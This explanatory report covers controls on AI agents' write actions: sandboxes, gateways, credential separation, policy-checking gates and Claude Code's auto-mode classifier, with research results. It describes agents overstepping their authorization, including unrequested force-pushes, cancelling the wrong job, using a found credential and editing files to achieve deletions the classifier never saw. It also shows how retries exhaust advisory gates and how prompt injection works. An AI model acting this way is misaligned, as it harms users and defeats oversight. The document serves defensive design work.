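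Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. Anthropic advises running the whole program inside a sandbox or container to put its editing tools, MCP servers and hooks behind the same boundary. Users may also be able to loosen the limits. The University of Vermont warns its Claude Code users that a user's permission to read a path overrides a ban on reading it in the sandbox settings. By contrast, a deny rule in managed settings is absolute. Reads matter here because an agent that can read a stored password may be able to use it to make a write.

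OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a sandbox mode that determines what a command can do and a separate approval policy that determines when Codex must stop and ask, according to the company's *Agent approvals & security*. On a user's own computer, the sandbox by default blocks network access and allows changes only in the workspace, which is the current project folder and some temporary folders. Within the workspace, Codex keeps `.git`, the project's version history, and `.codex`, a folder for its own settings, read-only. Without that protection, an agent could change the configuration that is supposed to restrain it.

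Because the settings are separate, a user can turn off all prompts and keep the sandbox, and Codex will then work within the sandbox's limits. A single flag removes both the prompts and the sandbox. Administrators can prevent this, and OpenAI's own configuration allows only the read-only and workspace modes.

Codex also asks for approval whenever a tool's developer has marked it as destructive, even if the same tool is marked read-only. Most of the harnesses Yao and colleagues examined ignored such marks.

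Sandboxes add some checks and replace others. OpenAI offers a second agent that reviews approval requests in place of the user, but it reviews only actions that already need approval, and most work inside the sandbox does not. Claude Code likewise runs sandboxed commands without a prompt by default, even if the user has a general rule to ask about every shell command. This is reasonable when the project is under version control and its files are easy to restore, but it gives little protection to work that exists only in the project folder.

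A sandbox also cannot check business decisions, because it controls only access to files and network addresses. If the order-desk agent needs to reach the payment provider's address, the sandbox will let through a £5,000 refund as well as a £5 one.

### Gateways and the systems that own the data

A gateway can distinguish the two refunds because it receives the tool's name and arguments. It also applies the same rules to every agent that connects through it, as WriteGuard does at Cloudflare. However, an agent with a shell and a valid token may be able to contact the service directly. A gateway is hard to bypass only if the service rejects requests from anywhere else.

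The service or database that stores the data is the one place every write to that data must reach. Databases control access through roles, which are accounts with defined permissions. In PostgreSQL, for example, an administrator can create a role for the agent and grant it only SELECT permission on the tables it needs. If the agent sends an UPDATE or a DELETE, the database rejects it, whether the statement came from an approved tool or from a script that nobody checked. Permissions can also apply to individual columns, so a role can be allowed to change an order's delivery address but not its price.

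A supposedly read-only role can end up with write access in two common ways. The agent may connect as the table's owner or as a superuser, both of which can bypass ordinary restrictions. It may also call a stored function, a small program kept in the database. PostgreSQL lets a function run with its owner's permissions, and by default any role can call a new function, so a role that can only read tables may still change data through a function someone else wrote. An administrator should find the functions that run this way and withdraw the agent's permission to call them.

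A role determines what kinds of change an account may make, but it does not show whether a customer asked for a particular change. The service can enforce some business rules, such as rejecting any refund above the price paid. It should also check facts that might change between approval and execution. But the service usually has no access to the conversation, so a check on what the customer asked for has to happen earlier. Most systems need one check in the harness or gateway, where the context is available, and another at the service, which covers every route a write can take.

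### Keeping write credentials away from the agent

A gate on one tool does little good if the agent can make the same change with a credential it finds elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did. Permission to propose a write therefore has to be separate from permission to make it. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that run networks and IT systems, defines each level of autonomy by the tools an agent can read with, the tools it can write with and the gates it cannot bypass. Under this scheme, an agent may draft a change to a network's configuration without authority to apply it.

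Credentials can enforce that separation. The cloud version of Codex gives a project's secrets to the setup stage, which installs the software the project needs, and removes them before the agent starts work. An agent that needs to write can send its writes to a gate that holds the credentials for it. The shop could divide its credentials like this.

| Holder | Credential | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
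| Order-desk agent | Read-only database role | Looking up orders and delivery details, but not card data |
| Order-desk agent | Key to the gate | Submitting a proposed write |
| Gate | Database role for updates | Adding notes, changing addresses and cancelling orders |
| Gate | Payment key | Refunding existing payments, with no power to make other transfers |
| Gate | Email token | Sending from the customer-service address |
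| Staff | Personal accounts | Deleting customers and editing the agent's guidelines or the gate's rules |

Suppose a customer asks for a £30 refund on a damaged lamp.

1. The agent looks up the order with its read-only role.
2. It calls the refund tool, which sends the order number, the amount and the reason to the gate.
3. The gate looks up the price paid and any earlier refunds in the payment records, and applies the shop's rules.
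4. If the refund passes, the gate sends the request to the payment provider with its own key and returns the result to the agent.

If planted instructions in a message lead the agent to try to pay someone directly, the attempt will fail because the agent has no key for making payments. It can only submit another proposal, which the gate will check like any other. Similarly, when an address change requires a verified customer, the gate should look for the verification in the shop's login records, not in the agent's call.

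This works only if the agent cannot access the gate's credentials. The gate should run as a separate service, under an account whose files and memory the agent's tools cannot read. If the payment key is in a settings file that the harness loads, any tool that reads files or runs commands could expose it. Each of the gate's keys in the table has narrow permissions because the gate may have bugs. A bug in its refund rule could then cause wrong refunds, but it could not delete customers or pay strangers.

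This arrangement is less convenient for the shop, which has another service to maintain, must change the gate for each new write tool, and cannot issue refunds while the gate is down. A small shop might reasonably start by putting the payment key behind the gate, since mistakes there cost the most, and let the agent write internal notes through an ordinary tool.

Old credentials can let the agent write without going through the gate. For each kind of write, the shop should list every credential that permits it and check which of them the agent's tools could read, including passwords in shared folders, settings files and the agent's own logs. It should then cancel those credentials or narrow what they permit. To check for any remaining way around the gate, someone can use the agent's credentials to attempt each write directly on a test copy of the shop's systems.

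## Checking a write against written rules

Once a gate controls the shop's payment key, it has to decide which refunds to pay. It can base much of that decision on written policy, such as a rule that refunds on an order may not exceed the price paid. Code can enforce some of these rules using the shop's records. Others depend on what the customer said, so enforcing them requires a model to read the conversation.

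### From cheap checks to costly ones

A gate should start with the checks that take the least work, because a call that fails one needs no more checking. The £30 refund on the damaged lamp could go through five checks.

| Check | What the gate reads | A refund that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Argument schema | The call alone | The amount is "thirty", or minus 30 |
| Existence and ownership | The order and the customer's login | The order belongs to someone else |
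| Preconditions | Delivery and payment records | The customer's payment never cleared |
| Limits | The customer's recent refunds | The 30-day total would pass £50 |
| Invariants | The records as the write would leave them | Refunds on the order would exceed its price |

A tool's argument schema lists the fields it accepts, with the type and range of each. Checking a call against the schema catches malformed calls, but a well-formed call can still break the policy. In the tests built for *AgentPolicyForge* (2026), every violating call uses a tool the agent is allowed to use. For example, the agent may be allowed to use a transfer tool but propose an amount above the limit. A gate that checked only the tool's name would miss all of these violations.

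Limits and invariants both involve sums, but a limit restricts what the agent may do without approval, and staff can exceed it. An invariant is a condition that must hold after every write, whoever makes it. The database is therefore a good place to enforce invariants, although ordinary databases support only some kinds. In PostgreSQL, a CHECK constraint can require a positive refund amount, a UNIQUE constraint can stop the same request number from appearing twice, and a foreign key can require that the order exists. *When the Application Layer Is Disposable* (Kalumin and Deshpande, 2026) points out that these constraints cannot directly express a bound on a count or sum across several rows, such as all the refunds on one order. One way around this is to keep a running total in the order's own row, where a CHECK can compare it with the price.

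Checks on sums can also give the wrong result because of timing. If two refund requests arrive together, each check may run before the other refund is recorded, so both will pass. Locking the order's row during the check and the write prevents this.

Leaving such checks to the agent works badly. Kalumin and Deshpande asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra to write database changes that should have followed six constraints, without stating the constraints in the prompt. None of the 60 answers contained a check. When they listed the constraints in the prompt, 40 of 60 answers added a condition that, if not met, made the change silently do nothing. Another 15 raised an error, four still had no check and one was empty. Only one of the 60 used PostgreSQL's general protection against simultaneous changes.

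### The gate function

Bilal and colleagues express the decision as a function that returns 1 to allow a write and 0 to deny it:

**g(a, E, Π) = 1 if Π(a) = 1 and I(x ⊕ a) = 1 and Integrity(E) = 1; otherwise 0**

- **a** is the proposed action, such as a £30 refund on the lamp.
- **Π** is the policy on access and changes. Π(a) is 1 if the policy permits the action.
- **x** is the current state of the records, and **x ⊕ a** is the state they would be in after the write. **I** is 1 if that new state satisfies every invariant.
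- **E** is the evidence, a record of the agent's tool calls and their results. **Integrity(E)** is 1 if the evidence comes from acceptable sources and is consistent.

Suppose the customer paid £48 for the lamp, and the shop refunded £20 six weeks ago because it arrived late. The policy lets the agent refund each customer up to £50 in any 30 days. The earlier refund is too old to count towards that limit, so only the new £30 refund counts and Π(a) = 1. But the new refund would bring total refunds on the order to £50, £2 more than the customer paid, so I(x ⊕ a) = 0 and the gate denies the write. It returns £28 as the maximum refund. If the agent then proposes £28, refunds on the order come to £48 and the invariant holds.

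The evidence must also pass the gate's checks. If the customer had pasted in a fake receipt for £84 and the agent had used it to justify the refund, Integrity(E) would be 0, because the price would not have come from the payment records. The gate also reads x from those records.

Bilal and colleagues note that even a sound gate guarantees only the policies and invariants that someone has modelled, and that stale evidence or a faulty checker can still let a bad write through. The formula does not establish that the lamp is broken. They also give a version with a risk score, which rises when a change could affect more things, is less familiar or is covered by fewer tests. The survey proposes these formulas as designs and does not test them.

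### Turning a policy into rules

A written policy has to be turned into specific checks before a gate can apply it. How many of those checks can be code depends on what information they require. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) sorts the requirements in the retail policy of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under written policies. None of the 28 requirements could be decided from the call's arguments alone. Fourteen needed a lookup, such as whether an order had been delivered, 13 depended on the conversation, such as whether the customer had explicitly agreed to the change, and one needed both. Code that reads only records could therefore decide about half of this policy. A shop could raise that share by having customers confirm changes with a button, which leaves a record.

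People can write the rules by hand. *TACT-Bench* (2026) did this for a set of customer-service tools, then replayed 116 correct tool calls to see whether the rules would obstruct legitimate work. Only 27 of the calls reached a rule, and the gate blocked none of them. This is encouraging, but the test was small and used only calls already known to comply. The rules also did not cover the dialogue, so a call that sent something to a verified contact on file looked correct even when the conversation made it a violation.

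A language model can write the rules faster than a person can, but it makes mistakes that a person would probably notice. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a model to translate policies into rules that a program then enforced without a model. One policy required the customer to be authenticated before any action. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until authentication, including the two lookup tools needed to authenticate, so no conversation could have got past that step. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools did not have. A program that compared the rules with the tools' schemas repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

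Some faulty rules pass that kind of inspection. Yu and colleagues replayed the rules they were developing over old transcripts and found one that would have refused 95.9% of calls to its tool in runs where the agent had completed the task without a gate. The order desk could run the same test on several weeks of refunds that staff consider correct, and examine each one the gate would have blocked.

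With the repaired rules, the share of state-changing calls that broke the coded parts of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% on τ²-bench's airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% on its retail tasks. The 66.3% figure depends on a strict reading of when the agent must ask for confirmation. Under a looser reading, it is 36.8%, which still leaves a large reduction.

The rules can also stop useful work. In a separate test on 16 banking tasks with no attack, the agent completed 70.8% with the gate and 79.2% without it. With so few tasks, the difference could be due to chance. One rule allowed payments only to recipients the user had named or paid before. It blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill.

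### How JevAct combines code with a judge

*Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system that uses code to check facts in the records and a second model, Kev-27B, to judge questions about the conversation. Kev-27B is a decision model, which takes questions with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text.

Before the agent starts work, Claude Opus 4.6 reads the policy and the tools' schemas. For each write tool, the model writes yes/no questions, a logical rule that combines the answers, and a Python function that checks dates, amounts and other facts in the records. The logical rule is necessary because a policy may allow an action on any of several grounds. The airline in τ²-bench, for example, allows a cancellation if any one of four conditions holds.

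The compiler then gets one chance to repair its code, using calls from earlier runs. On airline tasks held out from this process, the repair cut the code's false alarms from 11.3% to 1.4% of correct write calls. The developers also drop any question on which the judge confidently reports a violation in more than 10% of a tool's logged calls. This removed 17 of the 86 airline questions. The filter assumes that real violations are rare, so it could discard a good question if the agent breaks that rule often. Yu and colleagues found much higher violation rates on the same benchmark with a different agent, which suggests this is a real risk.

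When the agent proposes a write, JevAct handles it as follows.

1. The Python function checks the call's arguments against earlier tool results and lists any definite violations.
2. Kev answers the questions for that tool. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 or less. Every other answer counts as "yes".
3. JevAct flags the call if the code found a violation or the answers fail the logical rule. Otherwise the call runs.
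4. If JevAct flags the call, it discards the proposal and tells the agent which checks failed. The agent can correct the call, ask the customer for missing information or explain why it cannot help. It may also submit the same call again if it believes the call is right.
5. After a second flag, the feedback tells the agent to reply to the customer and not call the tool again. Whatever the agent proposes next runs without a check.

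The threshold is lenient. Suppose a question on the order desk asks whether the customer agreed to a partial refund. If Kev assigns a probability of 0.30, the customer probably didn't agree, but the answer counts as "yes" and the refund can go ahead. Similarly, if the Python function crashes, JevAct records no violation.

The last step matters more for safety, because an agent that proposes the same forbidden refund three times will use up its two revisions and succeed on the third attempt. JevAct therefore corrects an agent that responds to feedback, but it does not guarantee compliance. The design is meant to keep a mistaken check from blocking the agent forever. A builder who needs a guarantee could refuse the third attempt or send it to a person. The paper did not test these alternatives, which might complete fewer tasks.

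### What JevAct's results show about the write gate

The researchers ran each agent with and without JevAct, three times per task. They used two parts of τ²-bench, in which agents change airline bookings or solve customers' phone problems, and BFCL, which tests sequences of tool calls. BFCL has no written policy, so JevAct used two generic checks: whether the user had requested the change, and whether the agent had left any errors unresolved.

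| Benchmark | Checks | Change in tasks solved at least once | Change in tasks solved in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom, 114 tasks | Write gate and hand-off check | +16.0 points; all 8 agents rose | +16.9 points; all 8 rose |
| Airline, 50 tasks | Write gate | +5.0 points; 4 of 6 rose, 1 fell | +3.0 points; 4 of 6 rose, 2 fell |
| BFCL, 800 tasks | Two generic checks | +0.5 points; 4 of 9 rose, 5 fell | +3.2 points; all 9 rose |

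The large Telecom gains cannot be credited to the write gate, because JevAct also used a hand-off check on those tasks and the experiment did not test the two checks separately. The hand-off check stops the agent from giving up while required troubleshooting steps remain, and giving up early was the main way agents failed there. The gains may also depend on which model plays the customer. GPT-4.1 did so in the main experiment, but when gpt-oss-120b played the customer, the share of tasks solved in all three runs changed by −1.8 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

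The write gate had mixed results on Airline, the cleaner test. It seldom intervened, sending back between 0.03 and 0.39 proposals per run, depending on the agent. GPT-4.1 improved most, so the researchers used it to test the gate's components, running each of the 50 tasks once.

| Version of the gate | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No gate | 50.0% |
| Full gate | 72.0% |
| Code checks only | 68.0% |
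| Kev's questions only | 57.1% |
| Full gate with the smaller Kev-9B | 58.0% |
| Full gate with one revision | 68.0% |
| Every write flagged once, right or wrong | 50.0% |

Code alone came within two tasks of the full gate, and a single run of 50 tasks is noisy, so the judge's contribution is uncertain. In another comparison, averaged over three runs, GPT-4.1 solved 65.3% of tasks with the full gate and 52.0% without it.

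Flagging every write did not help GPT-4.1, which suggests that the agent benefited from the content of the checks. But with gpt-oss-120b, asking for a second attempt whether or not the call was wrong helped as much as the full gate. Both raised the share of tasks solved in all three runs from 32% to 42%.

In a separate test of the judge on 260 labelled airline calls, Kev-27B caught 32 of 101 incorrect calls at the 0.05 threshold, missing about two-thirds of them. It wrongly flagged only 2 of 159 correct calls. Kev-9B did worse, especially when the policy, conversation and tool results made a long input. Of the 32 incorrect calls with long inputs, it caught 2 and Kev-27B caught 11.

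*Think Before You Act* estimates that the judge costs $0.0003 to $0.0017 per task with the three sizes of Kev, $0.0020 to $0.0040 with open-weight language models, and $0.0127 to $0.0231 with models that companies sell through an online service. Agents solved about the same share of the airline tasks with Kev-27B as with the more expensive judges. The cost estimates leave out the agent itself and the work of compiling the policy, and they assume that the judge's hardware is always busy.

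### Guiding the whole procedure

Some policies require steps in a particular order, and many of those steps are not writes. A phone company's agent may have to diagnose a fault, tell the customer which setting to change and then confirm that the change worked. A write gate has nothing to check if the customer does this on their own phone.

Kang and colleagues' PolicyGuide system covers the whole procedure. GPT 5.4 turns the policy into a graph of steps and branches, which the researchers check by hand. After each customer message, a second model, called the verifier, checks which steps are complete, stops at the first unfinished one and gives the agent its next instruction. The verifier accepts a fact such as eligibility only if a tool result confirms it, but it can take the customer's own choices from their messages.

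Kang and colleagues compared PolicyGuide with an unguarded agent and with PolicyGuard, an earlier system that reads the conversation but checks only proposed writes. All three used GPT 5.4. The table gives the share of tasks that each solved in all four runs.

| Domain | No guard | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide | PolicyGuide's gain over no guard (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0.460 | 0.580 | 0.620 | 0.160 (0.020 to 0.300) |
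| Retail | 0.596 | 0.605 | 0.614 | 0.018 (−0.070 to 0.105) |
| Telecom | 0.193 | 0.202 | 0.614 | 0.421 (0.316 to 0.526) |

PolicyGuide helped most where the order of steps matters. By the researchers' count, 54.0% of the Telecom policy's requirements depend on order, compared with 3.6% of Retail's. Checking writes alone barely changed the Telecom result, which makes it more likely that JevAct's gains there came from its hand-off check. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different agents and judges.

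PolicyGuide also resisted manipulation better. In a test on 20 airline tasks, simulated customers made false claims to get forbidden changes. They succeeded in 8.7% of attempts against PolicyGuide, 12.5% against PolicyGuard and 20.0% against the unguarded agent.

The guidance added $0.34 to $0.56 per task, and conversations took about five and a half times as long. The order desk's policy resembles the Retail one, with few ordered procedures, so the shop might pay for the guidance and gain nothing.

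Like JevAct, PolicyGuide eventually lets writes through. It intercepts the first unauthorized write after each customer message, sends the agent corrective advice and then stops intercepting ordinary writes until the customer's next message. When Kang and colleagues forced an immediate retry at 13 saved points, all 13 writes went through. They describe the gate as advisory and suggest persistent interception for stricter uses.

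### Choosing between fixed and judged rules

Fixed rules are more predictable than a model judge. The code returns the same answer for the same call and records, so a builder can replay old cases after every change and see exactly what the gate will block. A bad rule also fails consistently, which makes it easier to find. A judge needs statistical testing, and its settings may not carry over to another model. Raising Kev-9B's threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 increased the number of bad calls it caught among shorter inputs from 8 to 16 of 69, without adding a false alarm.

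Both kinds of rule need upkeep. Someone has to revise the code when the policy changes, and copies of a rule can stop matching. *From Inference Routing to Agent Orchestration* (2026) gives the example of three teams that maintain the same policy in separate places, and a new threshold reaches only two of them. Generating every copy from one source prevents that mismatch, but a mistake in the source then reaches every copy. With a judge, a policy change may need only a reworded question, although the builder should still retest it on old cases.

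The order desk could use code to check ownership, refund totals and anything else in its records, and use a judge only for the few questions that depend on the conversation. Because the code's rules protect money, the gate should enforce them on every attempt, however many times the agent has revised its proposal. When the judge's answer is doubtful, the gate can return the proposal to the agent once or twice, then send it to a member of staff.

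Both methods enforce only the rules that someone has written. In Yu and colleagues' banking test, the gate stopped every payment to the attacker's account, but in 8 of 288 cases the agent sent the money the attacker had asked for to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed. A gate can refuse any write that no rule explicitly permits. This is sensible for the top risk tier, but it would block a lot of harmless work if it applied to every write.

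A write can follow every written rule and still not be what the customer asked for. In JevAct's test, 42 of the 101 incorrect airline calls failed none of the compiled questions, because those questions covered the airline's policy and not the particular request. The order desk has the same problem if a customer asks for a replacement lamp and the agent issues a £28 refund that follows all the shop's rules.

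## Checking a write against what the user asked for

If a customer asks for a replacement lamp and the agent tries to issue a refund, a gate can catch the mistake only by comparing the proposed write with what the customer said. People can ask for a replacement in too many ways for code to recognise them all, so builders usually have a second model make the comparison.

The most fully documented example is Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic released in March 2026 as a preview for teams. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the mode might allow risky actions when the user's intent was ambiguous, and this has turned out to be its main weakness.

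### How auto mode handled a tool call at launch

In the design that Anthropic published in March, many calls never reach the second model, which the company calls the classifier.

1. **Read-only tools and the user's own rules.** Tools that cannot change anything run at once. So do commands that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule, such as one for a code formatter. Auto mode suspends broad rules, such as one that allows every Python command, because they would let the most dangerous calls skip the classifier.
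2. **Edits inside the project.** Claude Code runs these without a check. This saves time, and Anthropic reasons that developers can review the changes through version control.
3. **Fast filter.** All other calls, including shell commands, web fetches and requests to outside services, go to the classifier. It gives a one-word answer, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If the answer is no, the call runs.
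4. **Reasoned decision.** If the filter flags the call, the same model reads the same input again, this time with an instruction to reason carefully first. Its second answer is final.

The agent usually responds to a block by finding another route, so a wrong block tends to add one retry. After repeated blocks, Claude Code asks the user, which stops an agent from trying variations until one gets through.

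The classifier is instructed to judge what a call would do, however harmless the wording looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to consider the script's contents. It then compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, using things the agent has no reason to trust, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's work. A few actions are exempt, such as installing packages that the project already lists.

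The final step is to check the write against the user's intent. Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized unless the user has said otherwise. In a case from Anthropic's incident log, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent picked the job with the most similar name. The classifier should block that cancellation because the job could belong to someone else. A question such as "can we fix this?" does not authorize a fix either.

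Claude Code can also hand part of a task to another agent. The first agent's instruction looks to the second like a request from the user, so everything it covers would seem authorized. The classifier therefore checks the instruction before the handover, while the user's words are still available for comparison. It also reviews the second agent's actions afterwards, but then only attaches a warning to the results.

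### What the classifier is not shown

Before each check, Claude Code removes the agent's messages and tool results from the transcript, so the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls.

The agent's messages could mislead the classifier, because an agent that has exceeded the user's request may have written that the user "implicitly approved" the action. Planted instructions arrive in tool results. If a file contains an instruction to post passwords to an outside address, the classifier never receives the file, but it can still recognise that the user did not ask for this. A separate probe scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that looks like an attack.

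Anthropic also tested the classifier with other inputs. Adding the agent's messages and the tool results made it worse at judging overeager actions. With only the tool calls, it had the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Withholding this material also removes useful evidence. If the user never mentioned job "abc123", the classifier cannot determine whether the agent found that number in a query result or made it up. Similarly, suppose the order desk's agent offers a refund or a replacement, and the customer answers "the second one, please". A judge that cannot read the agent's question cannot determine what the customer chose. The gate could avoid this by writing the confirmation question itself, from the details of the proposed call, and including it in the judge's input.

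### The published error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of tool calls.

| Test set | Error measured | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous calls allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous calls allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

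The second stage reviews only what the filter has flagged, so it can release calls but cannot catch anything the filter missed. It therefore lowers the false-block rate but raises the miss rate. Of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter alone would block about 850, and 40 would remain blocked after the second stage. On the synthetic leaks, misses rise from 18 to 57.

The limit of 20 blocks per session helps explain why Anthropic accepted this tradeoff. If wrong blocks were spread evenly, an agent making only harmless calls would reach the limit after about 235 calls with the filter alone, and after about 5,000 with both stages. The filter alone would therefore keep interrupting users, which auto mode was meant to avoid.

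The 17% figure is very uncertain because it amounts to about nine misses in 52 cases. A standard 95% confidence interval for the share of overeager actions the classifier misses runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The interval also doesn't account for how Anthropic found the cases. They came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they exclude harmful actions that nobody noticed.

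The filter's 6.6% miss rate does not match a whole number of misses in 52 actions, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. The figure may be an average over several runs, but Anthropic's post does not explain it. Either way, a handful of actions accounts for the whole difference between the two stages on this set.

### Mistaking a related approval for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. In one case, a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the agent made a force-push, which overwrites a branch's history on the shared server. The user had not mentioned that method. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier in the session, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. Anthropic tried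 rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

The order desk could easily make the same mistake. A customer who accepts a refund for one broken lamp has not agreed to return the other lamp in the order, and one who writes "please sort this out" has not asked for a cancellation. The judge has to find words that cover this action on this order, including the amount, and not just words about the same problem.

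The benchmark in *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether a judge can tell when an operation is authorized. Each language scenario has four contexts with the same request, policy and effect, but different evidence of authorization. Some contexts permit the operation and others forbid it, so a judge that responds only to the operation will get some of them wrong. Permission often comes in different forms, such as a current grant or an accepted handoff, so a judge that recognises only one form can also fail. A shop could build a small version by testing its judge on the same £28 refund after a customer has accepted a refund, asked whether one is possible, or asked for a replacement.

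### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). One reason it gave was a study in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than human reviewers did. By 12 November, interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Scripted runs still start in manual mode, where Claude Code denies any call that needs approval unless the developer has provided another way to approve it.

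The classifier's rules now have an explicit order of precedence, which Anthropic sets out in its documentation.

- **Hard denials** block an action whatever the user has said. The built-in one covers sending code or secrets to outside parties.
- **Soft denials** block destructive actions, but the user's intent or an exception can override them.
- **Exceptions** permit routine actions that a soft denial would otherwise catch.
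- **Explicit intent** overrides any remaining soft denial if the user described the exact action. "Clean up the repo" does not authorize a force-push, but "force-push this branch" does.

Hard denials limit the damage from the consent mistake, because the classifier doesn't have to decide whether the user agreed to the actions they cover. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. But the classifier still has to apply the rule correctly. For an absolute ban, Anthropic recommends a deny rule in managed settings, which takes effect before the classifier runs. A developer's own exception can override a soft denial added by the organization, so soft denials are weaker than an administrator might expect.

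Anthropic also now gives the classifier a git repository's current status before a command that could discard unsaved work, so it can check whether there is anything to lose. The classifier also considers whether a push is going to a public or private repository. This second check has a gap, because the classifier treats a repository as private unless the host and name, or something it can read in the conversation, suggest otherwise.

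Some defaults became looser. In March, the block rules covered pushing directly to a project's main branch. Auto mode now allows this in the repository where the agent is working, but still blocks force-pushes and changes that would expose secrets. If the check produces no verdict, Claude Code denies the action, whereas JevAct recorded no violation when its code crashed.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier before and after some of these changes by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic one set of successful attacks to work on and kept another for the retest. On the second set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. The result on the second set is better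 evidence because Anthropic had not seen those attacks. Neither result updates the 17% figure, which is for real actions by an agent that nobody was attacking.

### Independent tests and the edits that skip the classifier

The August figures came from Anthropic or from companies it had hired. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agreed that the classifier was better than constant prompts but noted that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study. He asked for more independent confirmation. Two university groups have tested auto mode, and both found much larger gaps.

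In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on requests with a clear purpose but an unclear scope. They wrote 128 prompts about deleting old branches, cancelling computing jobs, restarting services and removing stored files. The prompts varied in how precise they were, how many targets they matched and how much was at stake. Each had a fixed list of what the user had authorized the agent to change. Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them affected something outside the list for that prompt.

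| Test | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, real use | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Ji and colleagues, all changes | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| Changes the classifier checked | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Edits that skipped it | 100% of 51 | 0% of 42 |

More than a third of the changes (93 of 253) were edits to project files, which auto mode allows without running the classifier. In the file-removal tasks, the agent often could not find the usual deletion command, so it edited the project file that listed the stored objects, which had the same effect as deleting them. These edits accounted for 49 of the 78 misses in those tasks. The agent was using whichever tool was available, not trying to evade the check.

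Checking those edits would have helped, but the classifier also allowed most of the unauthorized changes that did reach it. Including the unchecked edits, auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorized changes when the prompt named a single target and 77.6% when it could match many. The mix of tasks explains part of that difference, but Ji and colleagues think the classifier may respond more to the size of an operation than to whether the user authorized its target. Withholding tool results from the classifier probably contributes to the misses, because the results would often show who owns a job or a branch.

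These rates should not replace the 17%, as Ji and colleagues stress. They designed the prompts to put permitted and forbidden targets close together, which ordinary requests seldom do, and used simulated commands whose absence pushed the agent towards editing files. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with 44 of the 50 labels they checked. The study covers only one model and the April version of auto mode. But it identifies a type of request on which auto mode gives little protection. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no permission checks, a difference of four tasks.

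The exemption for edits is the easier problem for a builder to fix. Version control makes a mistaken edit to source code easy to reverse, but it does not help if another program acts on the edited file within seconds. Files that control live systems, such as the reply guidelines for the order desk agent, should go through the check wherever they are stored.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies commands whose text does not reveal what they will do. For example, `make clean && make` normally deletes old build files and rebuilds the program, but the project's Makefile determines what "clean" deletes, and in one of the paper's examples it deletes the source code. Auto mode's classifier is instructed to examine scripts the agent has written during the session, but it never reads scripts that were already in the project, even if the agent opens them first.

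They ran auto mode on two sets of tasks and compared it with an agent that had no approval step.

| Tasks | Ended in harm, no approval | Ended in harm, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 682 coding requests with a hidden danger | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| 102 requests to run a tool containing harmful code | 71.6% | 62.7% |

The comparison is rough because the classifier ran on a substitute model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and the agent without approval used a different harness. A better-controlled test kept Claude Code, the agent and the judging model the same. It replaced auto mode's check with one that first runs the command in an isolated copy and reports what changed. Harm fell to 10.0% on the first set and 6.9% on the second, which suggests that the classifier lacked information about the commands' effects.

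Making the judge stricter would not have given it information about the command's effects. Wu and colleagues paired each dangerous tool with a harmless one that the agent ran with an identical command. A judge that read the full conversation blocked the harmless command in 61.8% of the pairs when it had no report of the effects, and in 1.0% when it had one.

### Codex's Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent handles the same decision differently. The reviewing agent described in OpenAI's *Auto-review* deals mainly with attempts to get outside the sandbox.

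| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| What the second model checks | Shell commands, web fetches and outside tools, unless a narrow rule allows them | Requests to leave the sandbox and tool calls that need approval |
| What skips the check | Read-only tools and edits inside the project | Everything the sandbox and tool rules allow |
| What the second model reads | The user's messages and the tool calls | Also the agent's visible messages and tool results, but not its hidden reasoning |
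| Limit on denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session, then manual approval | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, then Codex stops work on the current request |

The Codex reviewer can also look up information itself, although OpenAI says it rarely does. If it denies an action, the user can approve one retry of that exact action. The reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again if the policy does not let users override that kind of denial.

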